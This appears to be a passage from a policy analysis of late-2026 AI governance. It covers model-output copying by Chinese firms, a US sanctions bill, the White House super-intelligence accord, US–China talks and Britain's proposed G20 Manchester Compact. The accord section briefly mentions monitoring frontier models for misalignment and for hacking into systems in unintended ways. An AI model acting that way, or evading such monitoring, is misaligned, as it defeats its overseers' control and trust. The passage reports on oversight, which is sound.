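Governments can try to delay followers from catching up by making it harder for them to train on the outputs of leading models. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill under which the US government would identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models in this way. According to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), the bill would prompt officials to consider adding offenders to the Commerce Department's blacklist and imposing sanctions under emergency economic powers. The issue grew more urgent in July with the release of Kimi K3, which Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, described as squeezing a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

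Companies have tried blocking the practice themselves. OpenAI found that the practice continued and evolved when it introduced countermeasures, according to a news story carried by The Edge Singapore. Sanctions may not do much better. Z.ai was already on the blacklist when it trained GLM-5.3, and a company can hide behind intermediaries faster than officials can blacklist them. The bill would also cover only developers in China and Russia.

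Stricter checks on customers can themselves push users to rival developers. A laboratory that demands proof of identity, or refuses Chinese-owned subsidiaries as Anthropic does, turns away some legitimate users along with those who would copy its models by training on their outputs. Nobody has measured whether rivals lose more from being denied those outputs than they gain from the legitimate users.

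### Where agreement stands in late 2026

An agreement among the leading countries would affect all three quantities, because it would leave fewer developers to take over restricted work. As of early December 2026, there was no binding agreement. The table shows how the existing arrangements would apply to the three companies that received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Arrangement | xAI | Mistral | DeepSeek |
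|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Covered | Only if above the thresholds | Only if above the thresholds, and hard to fine |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered if it supplies the EU, but hard to fine |
| White House accord | Signed | Left out | Left out |
| US–China talks | Through Washington | Left out | Through Beijing |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | Through Washington | Through Paris | Through Beijing |

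President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

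The accord sets no penalties or timeline, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person safety board, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

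Because the accord restricts neither use nor speed, it gives nobody a reason to go elsewhere. It includes xAI but no Chinese developers. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch for Microsoft and Amazon, but neither company signed, although their cloud services are among the hosts that could police open-weight models. The accord's controls also suit closed models better, because Meta can't monitor a model like Muse Glimmer once people have downloaded it.

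The talks between Washington and Beijing are the only current way to reach the main Chinese developers. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026) that the September summit produced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Within about a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he met Xi again in Shenzhen and said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) noted that he gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements.

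Hedlin argues that the United States would bargain better over open weights if it had frontier open-weight models of its own. Both sides would then have something to give up, and Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a proposal as a way to hobble Chinese companies. This is plausible, but it means spreading more capability now in the hope of later reaching an agreement to limit it.

Britain is trying a larger group, the G20 forum of the largest economies. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on November 30 that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the home governments of all three failing companies, and no other arrangement here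 covers them as fully. Its declarations are not legally binding, however, so each government would have to pass its own rules. Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should wait for the international principles, according to Business Quarter, so Britain has no law of its own for other countries to copy.

The G20 also leaves out smaller countries with money and a strong interest in technology. The United Arab Emirates and Honduras, the two places that American embryo-editing companies have reportedly considered, are not members. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, which any country could join, but a country that wanted to attract displaced developers could decline to join.
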